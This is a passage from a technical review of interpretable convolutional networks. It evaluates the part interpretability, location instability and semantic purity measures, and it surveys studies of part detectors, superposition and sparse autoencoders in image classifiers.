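If a part is large but still below the upper limit, a filter's region can move around a lot within it and still match. For example, if the torso covers 15,000 pixels, a region of 4,000 pixels matches it anywhere inside, with an IoU of 0.27. A filter could respond to the shoulder in one photograph and the hip in the next and still count as a perfect torso filter. Merging the neck and wings into the torso makes this easier. The problem could affect many filters, since Zhang and colleagues assigned three quarters of the filters in their horse network to the torso when they named them by hand.

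#### Filters that respond to two parts

The threshold is also low enough to let mixed filters pass. Suppose the filter from the first example also responds to the cat's legs, which adds a second disc of 4,000 pixels. Its IoU with the head drops from 0.33 to 2,500/11,500, or 0.22, which is still high enough to match the head. Because only the best part counts, the response to the legs doesn't affect the score in any other way.

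In constrained networks, the mask layer may remove a filter's second peak before part interpretability is measured, because Zhang and colleagues compute it from the maps after that layer. Ordinary networks have no mask layer, so their second peaks remain. Some of the difference in scores could therefore come from the mask, even if the underlying filters are equally mixed. Applying the same mask to the ordinary network's maps before measuring them would separate the mask's effect from any difference in the filters.

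### Location instability

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2017) introduced location instability in *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph* to evaluate a method that separates the part patterns mixed together in a trained network's filters. They reasoned that if a pattern always represents the same part, its distance from other parts of the animal should vary little between photographs. A shoulder pattern, for example, should stay at about the same distance from the head.

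For each photograph, the evaluation takes the position $p_{\hat\mu}$ of the filter's strongest response and measures its distance from landmark $p_k$. It divides the distance by the diagonal of the image, which has width $w$ and height $h$, and computes the standard deviation over photographs:

$$d_I = \frac{\lVert p_k - p_{\hat\mu}\rVert}{\sqrt{w^2+h^2}}, \qquad D_{f,k} = \sqrt{\operatorname{var}_I(d_I)}$$

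Location instability is $D_{f,k}$ averaged over the landmarks and then over the filters in a layer. The explanatory graph paper used the 20 photographs with the strongest inferences for each pattern. For the interpretable CNN, Zhang and colleagues used the 100 photographs with the strongest responses among those that show the landmark.

Here are the distances from the head for two filters in four photographs, each 224 by 224 pixels with a diagonal of 317 pixels.

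| Photograph | Filter for one part | Filter that switches between head and legs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 pixels | 30 pixels |
| 2 | 34 pixels | 130 pixels |
| 3 | 28 pixels | 30 pixels |
| 4 | 36 pixels | 130 pixels |
| Standard deviation | 3.2 pixels | 50 pixels |
| Divided by the diagonal | 0.010 | 0.158 |

Rounding a peak's position to the 16-pixel grid of a 14 by 14 map typically adds a deviation of about 0.015. A peak at a uniformly random position in a square image has a deviation of 0.10 from a landmark in the centre and 0.20 from one in a corner. Ordinary VGG-16 networks score about 0.14 in the published comparisons, and random positions could score as low.

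#### Positions at a constant distance

The formula uses only distance, not direction. This is useful because a cat facing left and a cat facing right give the same values. But a peak that is always 60 pixels from the centre of the head has a deviation of zero for that landmark, even if it falls on an ear in one photograph, the chest in another and the background in a third.

Averaging over several landmarks reduces the problem. If three landmarks keep the same arrangement and do not lie in a line, only one point has a given set of distances from them. With two landmarks, as in the ILSVRC set, there are two such points, one on each side of the line through the landmarks. The head, neck and torso used for PASCAL VOC Part lie roughly in a line when an animal stands side-on, so the third landmark may add little.

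#### Positions fixed in the image

Cropping images to bounding boxes, as in the tests on single animals, tends to put heads in similar places. A filter that always responds near the middle of the image can therefore score well without detecting anything. If the heads in four crops are 70, 85, 60 and 85 pixels from the middle, this filter scores 0.033, much better than the filter that switches between head and legs.

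The size of the effect depends on how much the head's position varies across the real crops. Evaluators could measure this by scoring a detector that always chooses the same position, trying every position in turn, but the published comparisons include only trained networks. The part loss works against filters that always choose the same position, but the mask layer alone doesn't.

#### Which responses and categories count

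The calculation uses only the position where the filter responds most strongly in each photograph. If a filter responds to both the head and the legs, but always more strongly to the head, its location instability is the same as that of a filter that responds only to the head. The calculation also excludes photographs outside the 100 with the strongest responses.

For networks that distinguish several animals, Zhang and colleagues measure the instability of each constrained filter using the landmarks of its target category. Ordinary filters do not belong to a single category, so each is measured using the landmarks of whichever category gives it the lowest instability. This favours the ordinary networks and should make the measured advantage of constrained filters smaller.

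### Semantic purity

Semantic purity is the share of all responses that fall where the mask is positive. Zhang and colleagues compute it from maps before masking:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{\sum_f \sum_{i,j} x_{ij}\,\mathbf{1}(\hat t_{ij} > 0)}{\sum_f \sum_{i,j} x_{ij}}$$

Here $\hat t_{ij}$ is the mask's value at row $i$ and column $j$. Suppose a filter's responses to a cat photograph add up to 24 around the head, 18 around the legs and 6 elsewhere. If its peak is on the head and the legs lie outside the mask, its purity is 24/48, or 0.5. A filter with 22 around the head and 2 elsewhere has a purity of 0.92. A map with the same response everywhere has a purity of at most 25/196, or 0.13, because the mask covers at most 25 of the 196 positions.

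The formula adds up the responses of all filters before dividing, so filters with large responses dominate the result. If one filter has a total response of 1,000 and a purity of 0.9, and another has a total response of 100 and a purity of 0.2, the layer's purity is 0.84. The simple average of the two purities is 0.55.

Unlike the other measures, purity is lowered by a second peak even if that peak is always weaker than the first. But the mask that defines purity is also the positive template in the part loss, so high purity mainly shows that training reduced that loss. A wider mask also raises the purity of the same map, so scores are comparable only if the masks have the same width.

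Despite its name, semantic purity does not depend on what the image shows. A filter with one compact peak per photograph has a purity near 1, whether the peak is on a head, a tail or a fence. The explanatory graph paper used a different measure with a similar name, "purity of part semantics". For each pattern, Zhang and colleagues took the strongest detections that together made up about 30 percent of its total score, and asked people how many of them showed the same part. This measure compares the image regions directly, but it requires human labour.

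### Where the measures disagree

The following table shows the three measures applied to filters from a constrained network. Each cropped photograph shows an animal standing in a similar pose.

| What the filter responds to | Part interpretability | Location instability | Semantic purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The place where torso and tail join | often poor | good | good |
| Varying points on the torso | good | poor | good |
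| The head in half the photographs, the tail in the rest | about 0.5 or less | poor | good |
| The head and, more weakly, the legs | good | good | poor |
| The same image position every time | depends on what is there | fairly good | good |

Purity is the only measure that detects the problem with the filter in the fourth row, a mixture of the kind that motivated the interpretable CNN. It doesn't measure the problem in the second and third rows, where the response moves between photographs. A network should therefore do well on all three measures, and also be checked for fixed image positions, before its filters count as part filters.

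In the longer account, Zhang and colleagues compare part interpretability with location instability. Part interpretability assumes that a filter matches the outline of a named part. They explain that many filters represent unnamed parts instead, so an overlap as low as 0.04 or 0.2 is enough. Location instability can also be used for filters that represent unnamed parts, such as half a head. It uses only the centre of the filter's region, so uncertainty about the region's size doesn't affect it.

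Zhang and colleagues note that location instability has a weakness: it assumes that distances within an animal stay stable. A snake's head and tail cannot serve as landmarks because the distances between its parts change whenever it moves. Every animal in the three collections has a milder version of this problem. For example, the distance from a cat's head to its shoulder changes when the cat turns its head. Zhang and colleagues consider the measure robust overall, but they call the evaluation of filters "still an open problem". In a 2025 survey, Wan and colleagues also found no consensus on how to measure interpretability in visual recognition, and no single measure that met all the usual requirements.

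### Tests of measures that match filters to concepts

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examines 18 ways to score how well a concept describes a filter or other unit. Its example is a unit that responds to all pets and nothing else, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If the score depends only on the pictures that activate the unit, "animal" scores as high as "pet", because all of those pictures show animals. If it depends only on the pictures that show the concept, "dog" scores as high as "pet". IoU is higher for "pet" than for "animal" or "dog".

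Oikarinen and colleagues test each measure by making a concept's labels worse. One test randomly removes half of the labels, and the other randomly adds as many as there already are. The score of a well-described unit should fall in both tests, and a measure passes if the score falls for more than 90 percent of units in each. IoU passed in experiments on vision and language models, where its score fell for 94 percent of units when labels were removed and nearly 100 percent when they were added. Scores based only on the strongest responses never fell when labels were added. Oikarinen and colleagues count the human check in *Network Dissection* among these scores, which weakens the support that check gives to the automatic labels.

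The good result for IoU applies to the pooled measure and does not necessarily hold for part interpretability. Suppose a filter's region matches the outline of the head exactly in every photograph. If half the head's pixels lose their labels, or if the labelled area doubles, the IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. That is still above 0.2, so every photograph counts as a match and the part interpretability remains 1. The average of the IoU values would fall to 0.5 in both cases.

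Oikarinen and colleagues intended the tests as a minimum requirement. In other experiments, on units whose correct descriptions they knew, correlation between responses and labels separated correct from incorrect descriptions better than IoU did, with an average score of 0.88 against 0.81. They suggest that a threshold discards information about how strong the responses are, and that no single threshold suits all units. Part interpretability uses two thresholds, 0.5 percent for responses and 0.2 for overlap.

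## Part detectors in ordinary networks

Zhang and colleagues justified the part loss with an example of a filter that responded to both a cat's head and its legs, but one example cannot show how common such filters are. Several studies between 2014 and 2018 examined whole layers of networks trained without a part constraint, and all of them found filters that each represent one thing. The proportion of such filters depends heavily on which images the researchers looked at and what they counted as a match.

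### Object detectors in scene classifiers

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) compared two networks with the AlexNet architecture. One had learned to recognise 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, from 2.4 million photographs, and the other had learned the thousand object categories of ImageNet. For each filter, online workers looked at the 60 image regions that activated it most strongly, named what the regions had in common and marked the exceptions.

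In every layer, about 60 percent of the filters had a theme that fitted more than 75 percent of their regions. In the highest convolutional layer of the scene network, which has 256 filters, 15 filters detected buildings, 9 detected people and 6 detected lamps, each of a different type. Nobody had labelled any objects in the training photographs. The object network had more filters for object parts, including several for the bodies and legs of dogs.

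The scene network's filters mostly represented objects that help tell scenes apart. The number of filters for an object correlated at 0.84 with how often that object was the best clue to a scene category, and at only 0.54 with how often it appeared in photographs. This fits the idea that the classification loss determines what a filter represents. But 115 of the 256 filters did not detect objects, and Zhou and colleagues could not rule out that the network also relied on textures or parts.

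### How many parts have a filter

Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, looked for 105 annotated parts of 16 kinds of object in an AlexNet fine-tuned to detect objects. They treated every peak in a feature map as a detection of the part. Their method strongly favored the filters. They used photographs from the network's own training set, cropped to the object. For each filter and part, they trained a regression that moved and resized the detections to fit the part, and a search algorithm then picked the best group of filters for each part.

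Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted a detection as correct if its box and the annotated box had an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.4. They scored the filters by average precision, which is high when a detector finds most instances of a part with few false positives.

| Part | Average precision of the best single filter | Average precision of the best group |
|---|---|---|
| Horse's torso | 65.2 | 72.3 |
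| Cat's head | 53.9 | 59.1 |
| Cat's ear | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| Cat's tail | 2.2 | 6.1 |
| Cat's paw | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Mean of all 105 parts | 19.0 | 24.2 |

Even with this help, only 34 of the 105 parts exceeded 30 percent. They were mostly large parts or parts that distinguish the object well, such as wheels. For 71 parts, a group of filters found more than half of the instances, so many filters respond to a part but also to other things. Without the regression, the mean for single filters dropped from 19.0 to 6.1, which shows that a filter's raw receptive field fits most parts poorly.

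In a second experiment, two annotators looked at the ten photographs in each category that activated a filter most strongly. They accepted a concept if it fitted at least seven of them. On average across the 16 categories, 7 percent of the filters represented a part of that category, 3 percent represented background such as grass, and 10 percent represented something else, such as a colour or a piece of a part. The annotators found no concept for 78 percent.

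An average of 7 percent per category is compatible with a layer made up entirely of ideal part filters. If each of the 256 filters represented one part of one category and nothing in the other fifteen, the average would be one in sixteen, or 6.25 percent. There is stronger evidence of mixing in individual filters that respond to several different parts. One filter responded to the wheels of cars, the legs of cows and the paws of cats. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that these parts may share some property that people do not recognise. All three touch the ground, so even this filter may be less mixed than it appears.

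The filters that matter most for classification were much more likely to represent a part. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found about nine filters per category whose removal clearly lowered the class score, and 40 percent of those represented a part. Guo and Farrell (2025) looked at filters in later networks and report a similar pattern in *LMPNet for Weakly-supervised Keypoint Discovery*. Filters with stronger responses were more selective, while many others responded to several patterns. Most filters also responded to the most distinctive part, such as a bird's head, which left few for the rest of the animal.

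### Concepts spread over several filters

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, measured how much better a group of filters represents a concept than the best single filter does. They used the data set and the 0.5 percent response threshold of *Network Dissection*. For each concept, they learned one weight $w_k$ for each filter $k$ in a layer and predicted the concept's outline from the weighted sum

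$$M(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k \cdot \mathbf{1}\big(A_k(x) > T_k\big)\Big)$$

Here $A_k(x)$ is the feature map of filter $k$ for image $x$, $T_k$ is the filter's threshold, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a value between 0 and 1. Using only the best single filter corresponds to giving it all the weight.

In the highest convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a weighted combination of filters outlined 75.7 percent of 682 concepts at least as well as the best single filter. For deciding only whether a concept appeared in the image, the combination did at least as well on 88.1 percent of 1,189 concepts. It did worse mainly on concepts with few example images or very small objects, where the weights were hard to learn. Outlines were best with 8 filters for parts and 16 for whole objects.

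These numbers show that one filter rarely covers a whole concept, but not that each filter responds to several parts. A layer could use one filter for a cat's head from the front, another for the profile and a third for kittens, and each would still represent a single part. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found that filters did divide up the appearances of a part in this way. The groups of filters their search selected worked better than groups of the best individual filters, because the best individual filters often detected the same appearance of a part.

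Fong and Vedaldi also found filters that serve several concepts. One filter responded to the torsos of sheep, cows and horses. It would count as mixed under Zhang and colleagues' assumption that categories may not share parts, but as clean if sharing is allowed.

Like Zhang and colleagues, Fong and Vedaldi object to showing only a filter's strongest responses, and the objection applies to most of this evidence. In many photographs that contain a dog, the best single dog filter did not overlap the dog, often because no response reached the threshold. Fong and Vedaldi therefore show examples from each tenth of the score distribution. For single filters, only the examples from the upper tenths look interpretable.

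### The rotation experiment

At each position in an image, the 256 filters of AlexNet's highest convolutional layer give 256 responses, and any weighted sum of these responses could also detect a pattern. Earlier work had reported that random weighted sums were as interpretable as single filters. If so, a filter that detects a head would not be special. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the layer's responses.

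Two filters are enough to show what a rotation does. Suppose one filter responds to heads with strength $h$ and another to legs with strength $l$. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with

$$r_1 = \frac{h + l}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{l - h}{\sqrt 2}$$

A photograph with $h = 8$ and $l = 6$ gives $r_1 = 9.9$ and $r_2 = -1.4$. Because $r_1$ is high for both heads and legs, it doesn't represent one part. Both original values can still be recovered, since $(r_1 - r_2)/\sqrt 2$ gives 8 and $(r_1 + r_2)/\sqrt 2$ gives 6.

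Bau and colleagues did the same with all 256 filters of a network trained to recognise scenes. They multiplied the layer's output $f(x)$ by a random 256 by 256 rotation matrix $Q$, then matched the rotated maps to human concepts as they had the original ones. The number of distinct concepts fell by 80 percent, whereas it would have stayed about the same if most combinations of filters were interpretable. The number fell gradually as the rotation increased from none to the full $Q$.

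*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended account of the work, describes ten more full rotations for each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects. Rotation reduced the number of concepts in both networks, with a larger drop in the scene network, which had more to begin with. In an example with heads, the strongest responses of one rotated map looked highly consistent, but across the whole data set the map overlapped with heads less than the original filter did. This may explain why earlier work, which relied on the strongest responses, found no difference.

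The rotation does not change the network's ability to classify. If $g$ stands for the layers after the rotated one, the original network computes $g(f(x))$. A network that receives $r = Qf(x)$ can compute the same output as $g(Q^{\mathsf T} r)$, because $Q^{\mathsf T}$ reverses the rotation. In the extended account, the researchers also tested whether a network can learn from rotated responses. They froze the convolutional layers of a scene network with 50.3 percent accuracy and retrained the fully connected layers from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9 percent without the rotation and 51.7 percent with it.

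Bau and colleagues conclude that a network can classify accurately without filters that each represent one concept, and that learning to classify does not always produce them. Ordinary training still produces many such filters, probably in part because ReLU acts on each filter's output separately, which makes single filters different from arbitrary combinations of filters.

The experiment does not show that a network can have clean filters without losing accuracy. It made a layer more mixed, and a part constraint has to do the opposite. A rotation is also reversible, whereas a mask layer deletes responses that later layers cannot recover. There may also be no rotation that gives every useful pattern its own map, because rotating 256 maps produces only 256 maps, which is too few if the layer carries more patterns than that.

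### Superposition

A layer can represent more patterns than it has filters if each filter responds to more than one. Suppose a layer has two filters, but the next layer needs to detect three features: a cat's head, a car's wheel and a bird's wing. The first filter could respond to heads and wings, and the second to wheels and wings. The next layer can still separate the three using weighted sums and ReLU.

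| Visible in the photograph | Filter 1, $a$ | Filter 2, $b$ | Head: $\max(0, a-b)$ | Wheel: $\max(0, b-a)$ | Wing: $\max(0, a+b-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheel | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Head and wheel | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row shows the mistake that sharing causes. A head and a wheel together look like a wing to the layer, so it misses both and detects a wing that is not there. Whether sharing reduces the total number of mistakes depends on how often heads and wheels appear together. If each feature appears independently in a tenth of the photographs, sharing causes 29 mistakes per thousand photographs, while two clean filters, one for heads and one for wheels, cause 100 because they miss every wing. If each feature appears in half of the photographs, sharing causes 625 mistakes and clean filters cause 500.

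Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call this arrangement superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition* and show that small networks learn it without being explicitly trained to. They trained networks to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two numbers and then reconstruct the features through a ReLU. When all the features were usually present, the network used one number for each of the two most important features and did not store the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network stored four of them in two opposing pairs. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon, with some interference between them.

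Object parts fit the conditions for superposition well, because any one part, such as a cat's head or a car's wheel, is absent from most photographs. When two parts do appear together, they may fall on different positions in the feature map, which makes the network even less likely to confuse them. Fong and Vedaldi had pointed out that a layer has far fewer filters than a complex scene has concepts. But Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what their results imply for real networks, and nobody knows how many useful features a layer of VGG-16 has.

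Later work has not settled that question. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) describes a similar artificial task with a thousand features. The trained models represented frequent features better than rare ones. Weight decay, a common training setting that keeps weights small, changed the amount of superposition. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, clean and mixed units can coexist in one layer, with the most important or frequent features in units of their own. This would fit the AlexNet that Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues studied, in which the filters that contributed most to a class score were most likely to represent a part.

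If superposition is common in image classifiers, there is reason to expect that limiting each filter to one part would reduce accuracy. Under that limit, the two filters in the example could no longer represent wings. A third filter could represent them, so the loss in accuracy should depend on how many spare filters a layer has.

### Separating mixed responses after training

Researchers can also leave the filters mixed and separate their responses afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that takes the responses $x$ of a layer, turns them into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and reconstructs $x$ from that list. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the usual training objective as

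$$\min\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert x - f_{\text{dec}}(f_{\text{enc}}(x))\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f_{\text{enc}}(x)\rVert_1\Big]$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises large and numerous values in the list $f_{\text{enc}}(x)$, so that each entry tends to represent one recurring pattern. In the example with two filters, an autoencoder with three entries could learn exactly the three formulas in the table. It would also repeat the formulas' mistake on a photograph with a head and a wheel, because the single entry for a wing reconstructs both responses perfectly and incurs a smaller penalty than two entries would.

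*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to a ResNet-18 trained on images from a hundred ImageNet categories. The autoencoder had 16,384 entries, of which 16 could be active at once. To score an entry, the experimenters took the images that activated it most and calculated the share in the most frequent category. Giving more weight to the reconstruction of features that were already clean raised this score. The score measures categories rather than parts, so an entry that responded to the heads of some dogs and the tails of others in the same category would get the maximum score.

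The images that an entry responds to most strongly can be misleading about what it represents, just as they can for a filter. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) proposes changing an entry's value inside a vision network and having a language model explain the entry from the effect. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes methods closer to the interpretable CNN. These methods insert extra layers into a convolutional network to split its mixed channels into clean ones.

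Like other analyses of a finished network, an autoencoder that only takes a layer's responses as input doesn't change the network's filters or accuracy. Even if one of the autoencoder's features represents only a cat's head, that feature describes part of a calculation that still uses mixed filter responses.

### Differences between ordinary networks

Bau and colleagues also compared ordinary networks with one another and found conflicting hints about whether accuracy suffers when each filter represents one concept. Networks with more distinct object detectors tended to be more accurate on new tasks, but the networks also differed in architecture and training data, and those trained with human labels clustered separately from those trained without them. In a more controlled comparison, adding batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's responses during training, to an AlexNet raised its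 accuracy from 50.0 to 50.5 percent but clearly reduced the number of concepts its filters represented.

Widening the highest convolutional layer from 256 to 768 filters produced many more distinct concepts, and accuracy was 0.5 percentage points lower. Superposition in the filters would predict this increase in concepts, but the wider network also lacked the fully connected layers, so width may not explain the whole difference. The number of concepts barely rose further with 1,024 or 2,048 filters.

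None of these changes trained a filter to represent a part, so they cannot show how a part constraint affects the filters or accuracy. Fine-tuning can also change what a filter detects. The extended account reports that when an ImageNet network was fine-tuned to recognise scenes, 117 of the 256 filters in its highest convolutional layer came to detect a different concept, including one that switched from white dogs to waterfalls. The ordinary network in a comparison therefore needs the same fine-tuning as the constrained one.

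## Controlled comparisons of part semantics

For every interpretable CNN, Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned an ordinary network on the same photographs and labels. Both networks started with convolutional weights learned on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs and with new fully connected layers. The team did this with VGG-16 and three shallower architectures, AlexNet, VGG-M and VGG-S, which have five convolutional layers each.

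In the single-category task, a network learns to distinguish photographs cropped to one kind of animal from images of other categories. There are 37 of these tasks, one for each animal category in the three collections. In the multi-category task, one network distinguishes the six VOC Part animals or the thirty ILSVRC animals. Zhang and colleagues trained these networks with either a softmax loss or a logistic loss, which treats each category as a separate yes-or-no question.

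The two networks still differ in depth because the interpretable CNN has an extra convolutional layer. The main results describe the filters in that layer, and the main tables of the conference paper compare them with filters in the highest layer of an ordinary network that lacks the extra layer. In the longer account, Zhang and colleagues also report two controls that change how the main results should be read: ordinary networks with the extra layer, and networks with the mask layer but no part loss.

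### Part interpretability

The part constraint raised average part interpretability in all four architectures. The table shows the results on VOC Part.

| Network | One animal, ordinary | One animal, interpretable | Six animals (softmax), ordinary | Six animals (softmax), interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 | 0.654 | – | – |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 | 0.770 | 0.723 | 0.897 |
| VGG-M | 0.357 | 0.708 | 0.502 | 0.734 |
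| VGG-S | 0.257 | 0.390 | 0.435 | 0.601 |

In the single-category task, a filter in the ordinary VGG-16 matched its best part in about half of the photographs that show that part, compared with 77 percent for a filter in the interpretable version. VGG-S improved much less. Its score for sheep fell from 0.287 to 0.251, the only decrease among the 24 combinations of animal and architecture.

It is unclear why VGG-S did so badly, because its location instability improved about as much as that of the other networks. If the active regions in VGG-S are too small to overlap enough with a head or torso, its filters could have stable positions but low part interpretability.

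The ordinary VGG-16 scored much higher on six animals than on one, so scores from the two tasks are not comparable. The gap is possibly because each filter in a multi-category network is tested on the animal it responds to most. In a network for cats alone, every filter is tested on cats, including filters that mainly respond to the negative examples.

Zhang and colleagues do not report part interpretability for an ordinary network with an extra layer or for a network with only the mask. The rise from 0.495 to 0.770 therefore combines the effects of the layer, the mask and the loss. The mask may also affect the measurement itself, since it can remove a second peak before the evaluation.

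The mask could also raise the score without changing the filter itself, by spreading the strongest responses over more photographs. The evaluation keeps the strongest 0.5 percent of a filter's responses, which is about 98 positions in a hundred maps of 14 by 14. If strong responses come in clusters of four neighbouring positions, those 98 positions cover only about 25 photographs, and the filter cannot match a part in the others. The mask weakens the responses next to a peak by at least 29 percent, so more of the 98 positions can be peaks in different photographs.

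### Location instability and the extra layer

Location instability also improved in every architecture. On the ILSVRC set, it was lower in the interpretable network for all thirty animals with all four architectures. The longer account shows how much of the improvement an extra ordinary layer gives by itself. These are the averages for VGG-16:

| Task | Ordinary | Ordinary with extra layer | Interpretable |
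|---|---|---|---|
| One animal, VOC Part | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.096 |
| One animal, ILSVRC | 0.144 | 0.121 | 0.085 |
| Birds, CUB-200-2011 | 0.137 | 0.097 | 0.076 |
| Six animals (softmax), VOC Part | 0.142 | 0.099 | 0.075 |

On birds, the fall from 0.137 to 0.076 means that the typical variation in distance from a landmark drops from about 43 pixels to 24 in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The extra ordinary layer alone accounts for two thirds of that fall. It accounts for a similar share when the network distinguishes six animals, but only a third for single animals in VOC Part.

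Zhang and colleagues added this comparison for fairness and don't discuss why the extra layer helps. One reason may be that another 3 by 3 layer on top of VGG-16 increases the receptive field from 196 to 228 pixels, slightly more than the width of the photograph. The location of a filter's strongest response can then depend on combined evidence from the whole animal.

The extra layer accounts for 40 percent of the improvement in AlexNet and 60 percent in VGG-S on birds, but only 8 percent in AlexNet on single animals in VOC Part. A comparison that doesn't control for the extra layer can therefore greatly overstate what the part constraint achieves, by an amount that depends on the network and the data.

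### The mask without the part loss

For single animals in VOC Part, Zhang and colleagues also trained networks with the mask layer but without the part loss. The table gives the location instability of the top layer.

| Network | Ordinary | Ordinary with extra layer | Mask without part loss | Mask and part loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.140 | 0.136 | 0.089 | 0.088 |
| VGG-16 | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.096 |
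| VGG-M | 0.141 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.088 |
| VGG-S | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.090 | 0.089 |

The part loss makes almost no difference here. In VGG-16, adding it slightly worsens the average and the results for four of the six animals. The last two columns differ by at most 0.002, or less than one pixel in a 224-pixel photograph. The tables don't show variation between training runs, so differences this small could be due to chance.

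The table shows that the part loss, the main idea of the method, is not needed for the published improvement in location instability on VOC Part. This does not mean that the loss is useless, because no published network in this comparison has the loss without the mask. The loss alone might stabilise the filters as well as the mask does, in which case adding it to a network with a mask would bring little further improvement.

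### The lower of the two constrained layers

An interpretable CNN has two constrained layers, and the lower one gives a different result. Zhang and colleagues compared the lower layer's filters in VGG-16 with those at the same depth in an ordinary network that also had the extra layer.

| Data, one animal at a time | Ordinary | Mask without part loss | Mask and part loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC Part | 0.139 | 0.134 | 0.126 |
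| ILSVRC | 0.142 | 0.136 | 0.118 |

In this layer, the loss contributes more than the mask. On ILSVRC, the loss reduced location instability for all thirty animals. The largest reduction was for zebras, from 0.142 to 0.095, which fits the aim of discouraging filters that respond to stripes all over the body. On VOC Part, the loss reduced instability for five animals and increased it by only 0.001 for cats. Even with both the mask and the loss, average instability on VOC Part is only 9 percent lower than in the ordinary network.

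The mask has little effect on the lower layer but a large effect on the top layer. It cannot move the peak of the map it multiplies, because the largest value in the template falls on the strongest response. The improvement in the top layer must therefore come from training or from the masked maps that the layer receives.

A likely explanation is that the top filters combine many positions. Each of the 512 maps from the lower layer is empty except for a diamond around its peak. A top filter adds up weighted responses from these maps, so it tends to respond most strongly where several diamonds overlap. Suppose sixteen lower filters peak at points scattered independently around a cat's head. The average of their positions would vary only a quarter as much between photographs as each position does. Real filters are not independent, so the reduction in variation would be smaller, but the top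 filter could still have a stable peak without any of the lower filters representing one part.

If this explanation is right, the top filters may respond at a stable place because they combine many imprecise filters. Several of them might also peak at the same place and add little information about different parts. Researchers could test this by measuring the distance between the peaks of different top filters in each photograph.

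### Semantic purity

The part loss has a much clearer effect on semantic purity, the share of a filter's response that lies within its mask. Zhang and colleagues compared networks with and without the loss, keeping the mask layer in both.

| Network | VOC Part, without part loss | VOC Part, with part loss | ILSVRC, without part loss | ILSVRC, with part loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.370 | 0.566 | 0.372 | 0.595 |
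| VGG-M | 0.253 | 0.465 | 0.285 | 0.459 |
| VGG-S | 0.217 | 0.406 | 0.226 | 0.420 |

Purity improved for every animal in VOC Part with all three architectures. This is expected, since the loss directly rewards purity, but it confirms that the loss changes the maps before masking.

Filters trained with the loss are still far from the ideal of a single peak. On VOC Part, 43 percent of the response lies outside the mask in VGG-16, and 59 percent in VGG-S. Some of this may be weak background response rather than a second part, and purity does not distinguish the two. There are no purity results for ordinary networks, although the same diamond-shaped mask could be placed around each of their peaks.

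Purity and location instability can give such different results because weakening a filter's second peak raises purity but leaves location instability unchanged. In the top layer, the part loss seems mostly to weaken second peaks, concentrating responses around peaks that the extra layer and the mask have already made more stable.

Zhang and colleagues also show examples of lower-layer maps before masking. The maps look more concentrated when the network is trained with the loss, which is consistent with the purity scores. Because these are selected examples, they do not show how often the effect occurs.

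### Responses to target and other categories

A part filter should also respond only to its own category. Zhang and colleagues tested this on networks trained on the six VOC Part animals. They recorded the strongest response in each map and averaged these values separately for images of the filter's target category and for other images. The ratio of the two averages is a simple measure of class selectivity.

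| Network and classification loss | With part loss: target / other | Ratio | Mask only: target / other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, logistic | 948.9 / 81.5 | 11.6 | 40.5 / 12.9 | 3.1 |
| VGG-M, logistic | 107.9 / 7.5 | 14.4 | 18.6 / 6.3 | 3.0 |
| VGG-S, logistic | 32.1 / 10.5 | 3.1 | 18.9 / 8.2 | 2.3 |
| VGG-16, softmax | 106.7 / 5.1 | 20.9 | 67.0 / 6.0 | 11.2 |
| VGG-M, softmax | 6.2 / 1.1 | 5.6 | 4.7 / 1.1 | 4.3 |
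| VGG-S, softmax | 18.8 / 3.1 | 6.1 | 11.5 / 2.3 | 5.0 |

The part loss increased the ratio in all six comparisons. The increase ranged from small in VGG-S to large in VGG-16 and VGG-M with the logistic loss. In VGG-16 with the logistic loss, responses to other animals also became six times stronger, although the loss was meant to suppress them. This matters less than the ratio, because later layers can scale all responses down. But it means the filters became more selective mainly by responding more strongly to their own animal.

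Choosing each filter's target by its responses produces some selectivity, since even a filter whose responses differ slightly and randomly between animals would usually have a ratio above one. The averages also give more weight to filters with large responses, so selectivity could be high in a few strong filters and low in many weak ones.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023), whose later method *PICNN* assigns filters to categories, object that the interpretable CNN's filters are not class-specific because their training ignores classes. The exact formula for the part loss does ignore classes, but the training procedure uses the category labels. The measured ratios show that the filters clearly prefer one animal but do not respond to it exclusively. Guo and colleagues also point out that the method doesn't reveal which concept a filter represents, so people still need another tool to connect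 filters with named parts.

### A retest on newer networks and faces

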